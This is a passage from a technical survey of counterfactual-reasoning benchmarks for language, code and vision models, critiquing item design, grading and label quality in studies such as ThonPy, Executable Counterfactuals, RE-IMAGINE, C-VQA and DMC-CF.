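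The story mentions only the correlation, so a model needs outside knowledge to determine that it isn't causal. Removing all prior knowledge from this item would make it impossible to answer.

Raghavan and colleagues wrote a core set of stories by hand and dropped those with unclear causes. They then used language models to write variations, which they checked themselves. The result is 2,377 short stories in seven subject areas, with an average of 38 words each. Half have a chain of causes, and the rest have other structures, such as two causes of one event. Each comes with three wordings of the same request. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion that applies:

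| Criterion | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Events that the change doesn't affect stay the same | The sky clears because the professor played music |
| Events that the change does affect are different | Rain still cancels practice after the sport changes from soccer to badminton, which people can play indoors |
| Connecting words fit the new story | "Due to" a heatwave, a server room stays cool |
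| Quantities move in the right direction | A film comes out on streaming and in cinemas at once, but the edit doesn't mention lower cinema revenue |
| Unstated background facts stay the same | A woman walking east at 6 PM faces the setting sun |

GPT-5.4-Pro scored 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. The much smaller Gemma-27B scored 48.5%, and Llama3-8B scored 33.6%. The most common error was changing events that the intervention should not have affected. The wording of the request made almost no difference.

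Some of these errors depend on a convention. In one story, a steel alloy with too much carbon becomes brittle and fractures, and the task is to rewrite the story as if the alloy had not fractured. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the steel a better carbon content, which counts as wrong because an intervention on the fracture can't change what came before it. But the answer is reasonable as a backtracking counterfactual, which supposes a different past. An engineer who asks for the same rewrite might well want to know what would have prevented the fracture. All three wordings leave open whether the past can change. Adding "Keep everything that happened before the fracture as it was" to the request would settle this.

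Other items have doubtful reference answers. In one story, someone hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT-5.4-Pro was asked to edit the story so that there is plenty of parking all morning, and had the person leave after sunrise. The benchmark marks this as wrong, on the grounds that a morning ceremony requires an early start anyway. Most readers would assume that the person left early because of the parking. In another story, a gymnast holds a position on the rings for 4 seconds, and the request changes this to 3 minutes, far longer than a human body can manage. The reference answer has her tear a muscle and collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro had her finish the routine and was marked wrong, although the premise already suspends the limits of the human body for 3 minutes and doesn't specify when they apply again.

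The marking is also strict. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the responses, including its own. Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three people on 100 edits. The reported figures imply that a majority of the people accepted 67 of these edits, while the judge accepted 48. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, the people accepted the edit and the judge rejected it. If the judge's error rates were the same across the whole benchmark, the three leading models' average of 54% would be about 70% by human standards. Raghavan and colleagues defend the judge, saying that the people sometimes lacked specialist knowledge or overlooked bad grammar. The task was also hard for the people, who all agreed on only 65 of the 100 edits. Their instructions also required them to reject any edit that changed earlier events, so we can't tell from their verdicts how an ordinary reader would understand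 the steel question.

### When the premise contradicts what the model knows

The professor's story requires outside knowledge, and a false premise requires the model to set some of it aside. Many questions require both, such as "If Kyoto were in South Korea, which currency would a visitor to the temple Kinkaku-ji need?" The model has to use the facts that Kinkaku-ji is in Kyoto and that South Korea uses the won, but set aside the fact that Kyoto is in Japan. If it doesn't apply the premise, it will answer "yen".

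Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on synthetic and real problems that combine several facts in this way. The models generally performed poorly and often relied on stored knowledge alone. Simple additional training did not reliably fix this and often damaged the models' existing knowledge. This damage is serious here because a model that can no longer recall where Kinkaku-ji is can't answer the question, even if it reasons from the premise.

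*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) also attributes the drop in performance on counterfactual premises mainly to conflict with stored knowledge. Its review of earlier work adds that larger models often rely on their own knowledge over a conflicting text, depending partly on how coherent and reliable the text seems. Special prompts and training on counterfactual examples had not solved the problem, particularly for deductions with several steps. The six more recent models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026, including GPT-5.5, still sometimes drifted from the premise in long answers to open "what if" questions.

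On CLadder, by contrast, changing the variable names made little difference to GPT-4's average score, probably because a model can answer the questions without using any prior knowledge of the world. The Kyoto question requires it to set aside one fact and use two others. A benchmark can test whether a model sets aside only the right fact by asking a second question under the same premise, such as which currency a visitor to Tokyo Tower would need. The correct answer is still yen, but a model that has merely learned to use whatever the premise mentions will answer won.

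### Realistic, contradictory and invented content

An author who wants to measure the effect of prior knowledge can write the same question three times and change only the content:

| Content | Question | Answer from general knowledge | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A dam is the only thing that keeps the meadow from flooding. The dam held, and the meadow stayed dry. Would the meadow have flooded without the dam? | Yes | Yes |
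| Contradictory | Heavy rain is the only thing that keeps the meadow from flooding. It rained heavily, and the meadow stayed dry. Would the meadow have flooded without the rain? | No | Yes |
| Invented | A zorn is the only thing that keeps the meadow from prilling. There was a zorn, and the meadow did not prill. Would the meadow have prilled without the zorn? | None | Yes |

The words "the only thing" rule out unlisted causes, which CounterBench does not do. The contradictory version works because its correct answer differs from the one general knowledge suggests. A strange premise alone is not enough, because if the question said that rain floods the meadow by angering the river, the correct answer would be the ordinary one, and a model that ignored the premise would still get it right. The author also needs a matching set of questions whose correct answer is "no".

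Realistic questions are closest to what people ask, but they can't show whether the model used the premise. Contradictory questions can show this, though they may underestimate how well a model reasons when prior knowledge doesn't interfere. Invented questions remove both the help and the interference from prior knowledge, but they are harder to read.

An average over the three would hide most of this. Suppose that three models have these scores:

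| Model | Realistic | Contradictory | Invented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 50% | 70% |

Model A's accuracy depends on its prior knowledge. It is 25 points higher than on invented content when that knowledge agrees with the premise, and 25 points lower when it conflicts. Model B makes the same number of mistakes whatever the content, so its errors probably come from the reasoning itself. Model C can handle premises that conflict with its prior knowledge but does no better than chance with invented words. An easy question such as "Was there a zorn?" would help show whether Model C can follow the text at all.

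The invented version is needed even if the author cares only about conflict. The other two versions alone show that model A has a gap of 50 points, but not why. If it scored 94% on invented content, it would be a good reasoner that answers from the facts when a premise contradicts them, and it might need only a clearer instruction to accept the premise. If it scored 50%, it would be guessing whenever it couldn't recall the answer, and it would need to learn to reason.

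These comparisons assume that the model has learned the relevant facts. A premise that places Kyoto in South Korea creates no conflict for a model that hasn't learned which country Kyoto is in. Benchmark authors should therefore first test each model on the actual facts, in a separate conversation, and count an item as contradictory only for models that answer correctly.

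## Mathematics and programs

Counterfactual questions about mathematics and programs avoid many of the disputes that arise over stories and everyday events. Readers may disagree about whether a gymnast would have torn a muscle, but they can check a sum in base 8, and a computer can run a program under a changed rule to get the answer. A benchmark author can also state the change exactly. For example, "list positions start at 1 instead of 0" changes only one convention of a programming language.

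An item with an exact answer can still be a poor test. In some published items, the changed rule doesn't affect the answer, or the reference explanation is wrong. Running the code would have revealed either problem.

### Sums in other number bases

Wu and colleagues had models add two-digit numbers in base 10, the usual rule, and in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The sum 14 + 57, which is 71 in base 10 and 73 in base 8, comes out differently in every base, because the ones column adds up to eleven and each base carries at a different point:

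| Base | Ones column (4 + 7) | Written sum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Write 3, carry 1 | 73 |
| 9 | Write 2, carry 1 | 72 |
| 10 | Write 1, carry 1 | 71 |
| 11 | Write 0, carry 1 | 70 |
| 16 | Write B (the digit for eleven), carry nothing | 6B |

Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 one, 1,000 for each base. A sum like 12 + 34 would not show which base a model had used, because the answer is 46 in all five bases. As a comprehension check, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 8, for example, 20 comes after 17.

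These are the results for GPT-4 in 2023:

| Base | Plain question | Told to think step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 mostly understood which base it was in but still got many of the sums wrong, perhaps simply because the other bases are harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Their selection of sums also had the side effect that every sum in the base-8 and base-9 sets involves a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none.

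These differences don't explain the scores very well. GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right when asked plainly, so carrying was not the obstacle. It also did far better in base 8 than in base 9, although both require the same steps. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11, which suggests that the model had partly learned addition in the bases it was trained on, rather than addition in general.

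A single worked example raised GPT-4's score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, so the lower score understated what the model could do. But in bases 11 and 16, one example lowered the scores, and they rose clearly only with eight or more.

### Programs that count from one

For their programming task, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. One of their programs adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. Given the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 2, 122, those positions hold 5, 7 and 122 in Python, so the program returns 122. In ThonPy they hold 4, 6 and 2, so it returns 12.

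GPT-4, working step by step, predicted the output correctly for 73.5% of test cases in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy, which counts positions from 1 instead of 0. It passed 90.9% of the comprehension checks, such as naming the character at position 4 of "qrstu" ("u" in Python, "t" in ThonPy). GPT-3.5 fell from 54.0% to 10.6%, but it passed only 25.9% of the checks, so its low score may only reflect a failure to understand the new rule. An author who changes this rule must also decide details such as whether a list slice includes its end position. Python excludes it, while MATLAB and R, which count from 1, include it.

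Most programs give the same output under both rules, so Wu and colleagues kept only the 113 of 969 test cases whose outputs differ. In a companion task, the model writes the program itself. The change to ThonPy lowered GPT-4's success rate from 87.4% to 68.2% on all 164 problems and from 82.5% to 40.5% on the 53 where the numbering makes a difference, so the result for the full set understates the drop by more than half.

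Yang and colleagues use the same change of rule, numbering positions from 1, in HumanEval-Exe, but the one example they print does not test it. The program checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 and a threshold of 0.3, the output is True under both rules because 3.9 and 4.0 are only 0.1 apart. Any other list would also give the same output under both rules, because the program compares every pair of numbers and the distance between two numbers doesn't depend on how their positions are numbered.

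A model that ignores the changed rule therefore gets this item right. If the 981 items in HumanEval-Exe resemble the 969 test cases of Wu and colleagues, a model that ran every program correctly in ordinary Python would score about 88% on the counterfactual questions. GPT-5, the best of the seven models that Yang and colleagues tested, had an F1 of 0.72 for the counterfactual outcome, but we can't tell from that score whether it applied the new rule.

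Items whose answer doesn't change under the new rule can serve as a control, because a model that changes its answer whenever it sees a new rule will fail them. An author can run each program under both rules, sort the items by whether the output changes, and report a separate score for each group.

For sums in other bases, Yang and colleagues report an outcome F1 of 0.83 for GPT-5, 0.81 for o4-mini and 0.52 for Llama 4 Scout, all models from 2025. These scores are surprisingly low for such short calculations, given how well GPT-4 did after a few examples. The experimental settings may be part of the reason, because they end a model's answer at a line break, while the prompt asks for an answer spread over several lines. If the software followed that setting literally, it cut answers off after the first line. Testing a current model is easy, since a short script can produce a thousand new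 sums and their answers. The tester only has to decide whether to let the model run code, which would make the task trivial.

### Wrong methods and planted bugs

MalAlgoQA, which Shashank Sonkar and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the rules of mathematics and changes the method of the person solving the problem. Each wrong choice in its multiple-choice questions comes with the mistake that leads to it. One question asks for four numbers in order from highest to lowest:

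| Choice | List | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 235, 237, 254, 276 | Ordered from least to greatest |
| B | 237, 276, 235, 254 | Ordered from greatest to least by the ones digit |
| C | 276, 254, 237, 235 | Ordered correctly |
| D | 276, 254, 235, 237 | Switched the last two numbers |

In the version by Yang and colleagues, the model has to work out which choice follows from a different method. Choice B makes a good item because the ones digits run 7, 6, 5, 4, so the answer is certain, and because a model can find it only by carrying out a rule it would never use itself. Choice D is weaker because "switched the last two numbers" describes the wrong answer rather than a misunderstanding that would produce it.

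The question gives the student's method, so the model has nothing to infer about her. Withholding the method would turn the item into a structural counterfactual. The model would be told that a student follows some rule and chose B, and it would have to work out what she would have answered if the numbers had been 418, 432, 451 and 467. To do this, it must infer from her choice that she orders by the ones digit, then apply that rule to get 418, 467, 432, 451.

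In Open-Critic and Code-Preference, a "counterfactual" is a program with bugs planted in it. In Open-Critic, the model is given an explanation of the bugs and has to produce the faulty program. Code-Preference uses the reverse task.

The program that Yang and colleagues print for both is supposed to list every combination of three digits that contains no 5 and no repeated digit. The correct version uses three nested loops, each running from 0 to 9 (`range(10)` in Python), and prints a line whenever the three numbers differ from one another and from 5. There are nine digits to choose from, so it prints 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 lines. In the faulty version, the second loop runs from 0 to 99 (`range(100)`) and the third contains only 0 (`range(1)`). Trying each bug separately shows what it does:

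| Second loop | Third loop | Lines printed | Correct combinations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(10)` | `range(10)` | 504 | 504 |
| `range(100)` | `range(10)` | 6,984 | 504 |
| `range(10)` | `range(1)` | 56 | 56 |
| `range(100)` | `range(1)` | 776 | 56 |

The reference explanation identifies both faulty loops but gets their effects wrong. `range(100)` includes 0 to 9, so that loop only adds unwanted lines such as "1 37 2" and doesn't cause the program to miss any combinations, as the explanation claims. The missing combinations are all due to `range(1)`. With this second bug, every line still has three numbers and the last is always 0, but the explanation describes the results as combinations with one digit instead of three. A model that described the bugs correctly would contradict the reference answer.

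The program could still be used to ask a good counterfactual question, such as what the first printed line would have been if the two loops had been altered. The correct program's output begins with "0 1 2" and the faulty program's with "1 2 0". A model can work out the answer without running the code, and a computer can check it.

Yang and colleagues also used Open-Critic to test whether models can recover a mediator from several steps earlier. o4-mini's F1 score was 0.72 at one step, 0.64 at two and 0.10 at three. They attribute the drop to limited working memory. That explanation doesn't fit well with the results of *Executable Counterfactuals*, where the same model usually traced programs with loops correctly, so the three-step items may have been flawed.

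### Programs with hidden numbers

Unlike the other tasks in this domain, the programs in *Executable Counterfactuals*, such as the one with the hidden r, require abduction, because the model has to use one observed run to infer what is hidden.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 draft templates, checked them by hand, and generated the programs from them. A template has gaps for whole blocks of code, such as the condition of a branch or the calculation inside it, and smaller gaps for operators and numbers. One template can therefore produce programs that differ in structure as well as in numbers. Software runs each program to confirm that it works, and discards programs too similar to those already kept.

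There are four groups of test programs. The scores are the share of items for which the model's answer exactly matched the reference:

| Group | Items | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short branches, one hidden number | 500 | 76.2% | 60.6% | 25.6% |
| Long nested branches, one hidden number | 480 | 90.2% | 59.0% | 32.9% |
| Branches and simple loops, three hidden numbers | 575 | 42.3% | 58.8% | 41.7% |
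| "While" loops, one hidden number | 480 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 4.4% |

An item can have several correct answers, because different hidden numbers may fit the same observation. Suppose that a program multiplies its input x by a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8 and returns the last digit. For x = 5 it returned 5, so r must be odd, which leaves 3, 5 and 7. For x = 3 it would have returned 9, 5 or 1, so the reference answer is the set {1, 5, 9}. A model that answers only "5" does not match this set exactly and gets no credit on that measure. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. On short branches, o4-mini had an average F1 of 91.1%, against 76.2% for exact matches, so many of its failures were partly right.

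The correct set can depend on which values r may take. Without the limit of 8, r could also be 9 or 11, and the program could also have returned 7 or 3. The test prompts printed in the paper list the hidden numbers as inputs to the program but give no range for them, so a solver who considered more values than the benchmark did could lose marks.

The abstract reports that the accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 drops by "25-40%" from the interventional versions, which disclose the hidden number, to the versions that conceal it. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score. The drop also varies a lot between groups. The paper describes o4-mini as nearly perfect on the disclosed versions. If that means close to 100%, hiding the number lowered its accuracy by about 10 points on long branches, 25 on short ones and almost 60 when there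 were three hidden numbers. In the last case, the model has to narrow down three unknowns from a single output, which may take a long search even with the right method.

### A hidden fee

The researchers also wrote word problems with a hidden cost. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an undisclosed service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost.

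The intended solution begins by working out the fee per tray. Six trays at the discounted price come to 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88, which leaves $3.00 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays then cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

But a model can get the same answer without finding the fee. Everything in this problem is charged per tray, so the model can divide $353.88 by 6 and multiply by 11. If the fee were a flat charge for the whole order, this shortcut would fail, but the model could add the discounted price of five more trays to the old total. The researchers confirmed that changing the hidden fee changes the answer. However, changing the fee also changes the total given to the model, so this check can't detect either shortcut.

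A better question would be what six trays would have cost if the service fee had been twice as high. The answer is $356.88, and a model has to find the $3.00 to calculate it.

Hiding the fee lowered the scores even with these shortcuts available. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the problems when given the hidden value and 68.6% without it. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 95.1% to 82.2%.

### Training by imitation and by reinforcement

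*Executable Counterfactuals* also tests whether training can teach models to handle hidden numbers. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models in two ways, using only programs with short branches. In imitation, the models learned to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger model on 5,500 problems. In reinforcement learning, they tried the problems themselves and got a reward whenever their answer matched the full reference set. The model with 7 billion parameters had these exact-match scores:

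| Group | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short branches | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Long nested branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both worked on the kind of program used in training, but reinforcement learning carried over better to the other kinds. It also improved word-problem scores at every model size, while imitation did not. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was a partial exception. It scored 44.4% on short branches with imitation and 20.2% with reinforcement learning, though it scored higher with reinforcement learning on the three other groups.

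The paper concludes that reinforcement learning teaches a general skill and imitation does not, but both claims are somewhat too strong. Imitation raised scores on problems with three hidden numbers by 5 to 13 points in all three model sizes. With reinforcement learning, the score on problems with "while" loops rose only from 3% to 8%. The results for the trained models also cover only the versions with hidden numbers, so part of the improvement could come from running programs more accurately. Scores on the disclosed versions would help show how much.

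The researchers tried to separate planning from calculation by having o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning once for each. Models trained with reinforcement learning got the highest marks for planning. However, under the grading instructions, a model that starts by listing possible values of the hidden number gets the lowest planning mark. The hidden number has only seven possible values, so trying each one and keeping those that reproduce the observed output is a good way to perform abduction.

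### New versions of existing problems

An author can also start from existing problems and change them with software. Xu and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Their method, RE-IMAGINE, turns a problem into a short Python program, alters the program and runs it to get the new answer. GPT-4o then describes the alteration in English. To check the description, GPT-4o also translates the new problem back into code, which must produce the same answer as the altered program.

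Suppose that a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3 for breakfast, uses 4 for muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns 9 × 2 = $18. Five of the six kinds of change might look like this:

| Change | Example | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| New values | 20 eggs, 5 eaten, 6 in muffins, $3 each | $27 |
| Useless information | Baking takes her twice as many minutes as she uses eggs | $18 |
| Counterfactual | Assume that she used 7 eggs for muffins | $12 |
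| Added dependence | She also gives 2 eggs to a neighbour before selling the rest | $14 |
| Inserted condition | If she has fewer than 20 eggs, she does not bake | $26 |

The sixth treats a cause and the final result as yes-or-no variables to estimate whether the cause is necessary or sufficient for the result. In all six, the problem includes everything the model needs, so even the change called "counterfactual" is an intervention.

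Most of the GPT, Llama and Phi models that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025 solved about 95% of the original problems. Nearly all of them scored around ten points lower when the problems had new values, although the solution method was the same. The last three changes in the table lowered scores further. Invalid problems explain only a little of these drops. A manual review found that 3.3% of the problems with new values were invalid, as were 5% to 7% of those with the last three changes.

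The changed problems usually need one more step, so the models may again be doing worse because the questions are harder, not because they are counterfactual. When Xu and colleagues compared problems with the same number of arithmetic operations, the models still did worse on the changed versions. They also did worse on three-operation problems with one of the last three changes than on original problems with seven operations. This is good evidence that extra arithmetic was not the main cause. But counting operations doesn't capture the work of going back to an earlier sentence and correcting it, which the last three changes all require.

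Unfamiliarity with the changed problems partly explains the lower scores too. The eight solved examples in the prompts were all original problems, and most models improved considerably when Xu and colleagues also included solved examples of changed problems.

One comparison uses CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions whose output the model has to predict. The same change can appear directly in the code or in a note after the original code that asks the model to imagine it. Both versions describe the same program and have the same answer, so any difference in score comes from having to apply the change. Models scored lower with the note.

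*Better Think Thrice* tests models without a reference answer for the changed problem. The model solves the original problem, then a changed version, and then a third version that undoes the change. It is consistent if its first and third answers agree. In the egg problem, a model might answer $18, then $12 when 7 eggs go into the muffins, then $18 again. In 2026 experiments with small open models, most were correct more often than consistent on GSM8K, while on CRUXEval they were generally consistent more often than correct.

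A model can pass this test without any counterfactual reasoning by repeating its first answer, which is still in its context when it generates the third. For example, it could answer $18, $500 and $18. The paper suggests generating the three answers separately where this is a concern, but a model could still cancel the two changes and solve the original problem again. When a program can compute the middle answer, as it can for the egg problem, checking that answer directly is better.

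## Images and video

Scores on questions about images and video are harder to interpret than scores on questions about programs or sums, which give the model all the facts it needs in words. With a photograph or a video, the model must first extract the facts from the picture, so it may reason well but answer incorrectly because it misperceived the scene. It may also answer correctly without using the picture if the wording of the question gives the answer away.

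### Two more plates

*What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) presents C-VQA, a benchmark built by adding suppositions to questions from VQAv2, an existing set of questions about photographs. One photograph shows a single plate. The original question is how many plates there are, and the new one is "How many plates would there be if 2 more plates were added?"

The model has to count one plate (perception) and then work out 1 + 2 = 3 (inference). Its answers to both questions together often show which step failed:

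| Original question | With two more plates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Both steps are right |
| 2 | 4 | The model miscounted, then added correctly |
| 1 | 1 | It counted correctly and ignored the supposition |
| 1 | 2 | It counted correctly and repeated the number in the question |
| 2 | 3 | It got the right answer by luck, or counted differently the second time |

Neither step requires causal knowledge, because nothing else in the question depends on the number of plates. Of C-VQA's 3,144 questions about photographs, 1,150 change a count directly like this. Another 864 change it indirectly, for example by asking how many cats there would be if the TV was off. If a photograph shows three cats and one of them is on the TV screen, the answer is two, but the model has to know what switching off a television does to work that out. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*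 (2025) estimates that only 0.92% of the validation questions in VQA, the predecessor of VQAv2, involve causal reasoning, so most of the causal content in C-VQA has to come from the added suppositions.

The other 1,130 questions have yes-or-no answers. The researchers had ChatGPT write them by reversing the original answer and then inventing a supposition that would make the reversed answer true. As with the treasure chest, a model can therefore do well by reversing the factual answer. The supposition also tends to contain the answer. The instructions to ChatGPT gave eight examples, including "Would the sky be clear if it was cloudy?" and "Would these vegetables be cooked if they were raw?", and a reader can answer all eight without a picture. At least two people checked each image and removed questions unrelated to it, but a question can be related to an image and still be answerable without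 it.

These are some of the 2023 results, with the original question first and the counterfactual one second:

| Model | Direct counting | Indirect counting | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 62.0% → 41.0% | 66.4% → 41.2% | 88.0% → 60.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 43.4% → 32.3% | 49.1% → 37.5% | 77.8% → 75.1% |
| ViperGPT | 83.8% → 71.4% | 78.6% → 30.2% | 95.0% → 28.2% |
| GPT-4V (on a tenth of the questions) | 50.4% → 14.6% | 56.8% → 40.7% | 65.9% → 48.0% |

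ViperGPT writes a short program that calls image-recognition tools. It scored 28.2%, far worse than guessing. It may have often ignored the supposition and given the original answer, which is wrong under the supposition. Zhang and colleagues found programs that ignored it. GPT-4V scored 48.0%, also below the 55.1% that a model would get by always answering "no".

We can learn little about the two steps from the averages. LLaVA-1.5 answered 62% of the direct counting items and 41% of their counterfactual versions correctly. Among the items it counted correctly, its success rate on the counterfactual could be anywhere from 5% to 66%, depending on how much the two sets of correct answers overlap. An older LLaVA model often got the counterfactual right and the original wrong, although its identical scores of 31.2% on the two versions might suggest that the supposition made no difference. Papers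 should therefore report results for each pair of questions as well as the averages.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models on the same photographs, and GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.72 for the counterfactual counts. Their prompt for this task also supplied the correct variables, which for the plate item include "original plate count (1)". For that item, GPT-5 only had to add 1 and 2, so the low score probably reflects the scoring or the experimental settings more than GPT-5's ability. In another experiment, they gave models the output of an object detector to help with perception. Adding the reported gain for Llama 4 Scout on counting images (32.0) to its earlier score (73.6) gives 105.6, which is above the maximum of 100, so it is unclear how much the detector helped.

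### Captions that differ in one noun

In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) changed the pictures themselves. They started with captions from COCO, a large photograph collection, and had a language model replace one noun in each. In one caption, the remote in a lounging child's hand became a toy. An image generator then made a picture for each caption. Changing one word of a prompt can also change the child's face, his clothes and the room. To prevent this, the researchers used a technique that makes the generator share much of its internal processing between the two pictures. They generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, filtered them automatically and kept the best, which left 17,410 pairs.

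As with other minimally edited pairs, matching these pictures to their captions involves no causal inference, because a model only has to see whether the child is holding a remote or a toy. The researchers made the only intervention when they created the pictures, by changing a word and keeping the rest of the drawing process nearly constant.

The labels are also unreliable. Annotators chose the intended caption for 79.1% of the pictures drawn from original captions and 67.3% of those drawn from altered ones, so both pictures pass this check in somewhere between 46% and 67% of pairs. In some pairs, both captions can fit the same picture. For example, one pair describes a grizzly bear "with grass in the background" and "with deer in the background", but deer often stand on grass.

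BridgeTower, a model that matches images with text, ranked the right caption first for 21.7% of the pictures, about half its rate on the original photographs. On the pictures that passed the human check, it reached 26.4%. Faulty pictures therefore seem to explain part of the drop, although the checked set also has fewer captions to choose from.

An author could turn such pairs into a causal test by showing only the first picture, describing a change, and asking which of several pictures would result. If the change removes a lamp, its light on the wall should also disappear, while the furniture stays in place. Wrong options could leave the light on the wall or move a chair.

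### Building a second change into a video question

*DMC-CF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,614 real videos, averaging about nine seconds, in which one event visibly causes another. Annotators described the events and wrote 5,317 counterfactual questions. *DMC-CF* then uses a multimodal model (one that accepts images or video as well as text) to extract a causal graph from each video and its annotations, and generates further questions from the graphs.

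One of their examples is a block that slides to the right along a rough wooden board, slows down and stops. An annotator might suppose that the board is perfectly smooth, in which case the block would slide off the end. Applied to this video, the method would produce four kinds of question, all about whether the block would slide off:

| Subset | Supposition | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
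| First level, yes | The board is smooth | Yes | The annotator's own answer |
| First level, no | The block starts out moving right | No | This was already true, and the block stopped |
| Second level, yes | The board is smooth, and the block starts out moving right | Yes | The second condition changes nothing |
| Second level, no | The board is smooth, and the block starts at rest | No | The second change prevents the sliding |

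The first-level "no" questions take their supposition from a randomly chosen condition in the graph of the actual video. The second-level "yes" questions add such a condition to the annotator's supposition. For the second-level "no" questions, the model that extracted the graph generates a new change that should prevent an intermediate event and thereby the outcome. The way each question is built determines its label, so nobody has to answer the new questions by hand.

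These are the accuracies for each subset. The last two columns show the sum of the "yes" and "no" accuracies for a level, minus 100. A perfect model scores 100, and a model scores 0 if it answers "yes" equally often whatever the correct answer is.

| Model | First level, no | First level, yes | Second level, no | Second level, yes | Margin, first level | Margin, second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
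| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 59.9% | 49.3% | 61.2% | 50 | 10 |
| Claude 4 | 85.0% | 72.6% | 46.4% | 69.9% | 58 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 86.3% | 53.1% | 73.7% | 74 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 92.4% | 42.8% | 68.1% | 28.5% | 35 | −3 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 80.2% | 84.4% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 65 | 10 |

GPT-5.2 answers "no" to about 65% of first-level questions, although "no" is correct for only half of them. It answers "no" to about 44% of second-level questions, so it is not consistently biased towards "no". It may reject outcomes that contradict what the video shows, but overlook the second change when a question contains two. Qwen3-VL Instruct scores highest on second-level questions whose correct answer is "no", but only because it answers "no" to about 70% of all second-level questions.

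The comparison between models is also slightly unfair, because Gemini and Qwen received the videos themselves, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 received one still every two seconds, or about five for an average clip. Some of the errors GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 made may come from events between stills.

### Wrong labels or weak reasoning?

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score fell from 87.3% on the first level to 63.3% on the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to the difficulty of reasoning about several changes at once. Errors in the extracted graphs could also contribute, because a wrong graph can produce a wrong label.

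Suppose the outcome in the block question is "the block ends up on the floor", and the second change makes the block start out moving left instead of right. The intermediate event, sliding to the right, no longer happens, so the method gives the label "no". But on a smooth board the block would slide off the left end and still land on the floor. Blocking one route to an outcome prevents it only if there is no other route, and an arrow in a graph doesn't show whether there is one.

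We can estimate how many labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole drop. If Gemini still answered 88.2% of the second-level "no" questions correctly, but a share *e* of the labels were wrong, its measured score would be roughly 88.2 − 76.4*e*. A score of 53.1% would require 46% of the labels to be wrong, which seems too many. But if 20% were wrong, the score would fall to about 73%, which would account for 15 of the 35 points lost.

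Gemini scored 12.6 points lower on the second-level "yes" questions than on the first-level ones, even though the added condition was already true and shouldn't affect the answer. The extra condition may have distracted the model, or the extracted condition may have been false or unclear. The two sets also differ in their videos, since only some graphs allow a second change.

In the human check, people rated 50 second-level "no" questions from 1 to 5 on how much the answer depends on the video (3.2 on average, where 3 means moderately) and on freedom from invented content (4.1). They did not check whether "no" was the right answer. The researchers also compared questions generated by two models. Gemini scored 62.1% on its own questions and 56.1% on those from Qwen3-VL Thinking, and GPT-5.2 scored 55.2% and 50.5%. The researchers call such differences minor, but a gap of five or six points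 is large when the scores are this close to 50%. One generator may make more labelling errors or write harder questions.

If two people watched the video and answered a random sample of 200 second-level questions without seeing the labels, their answers would give a direct estimate of the error rate. They would also provide a human score, which DMC-CF lacks.

### Kitchens, pendulums and other scenes

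CounterVQA, from November 2025, also relies on extracted graphs, but people checked a sample of them. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 3,987 questions about 712 videos of activities such as cooking, dancing and repairing bicycles. To build the graphs, one copy of a language model proposed causal links between actions, a second assessed them, a third looked for flaws and a fourth decided which to accept. In the sample, about 88% of the accepted links were correct, and the graphs contained about 96% of the true links.

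The questions come in three levels:

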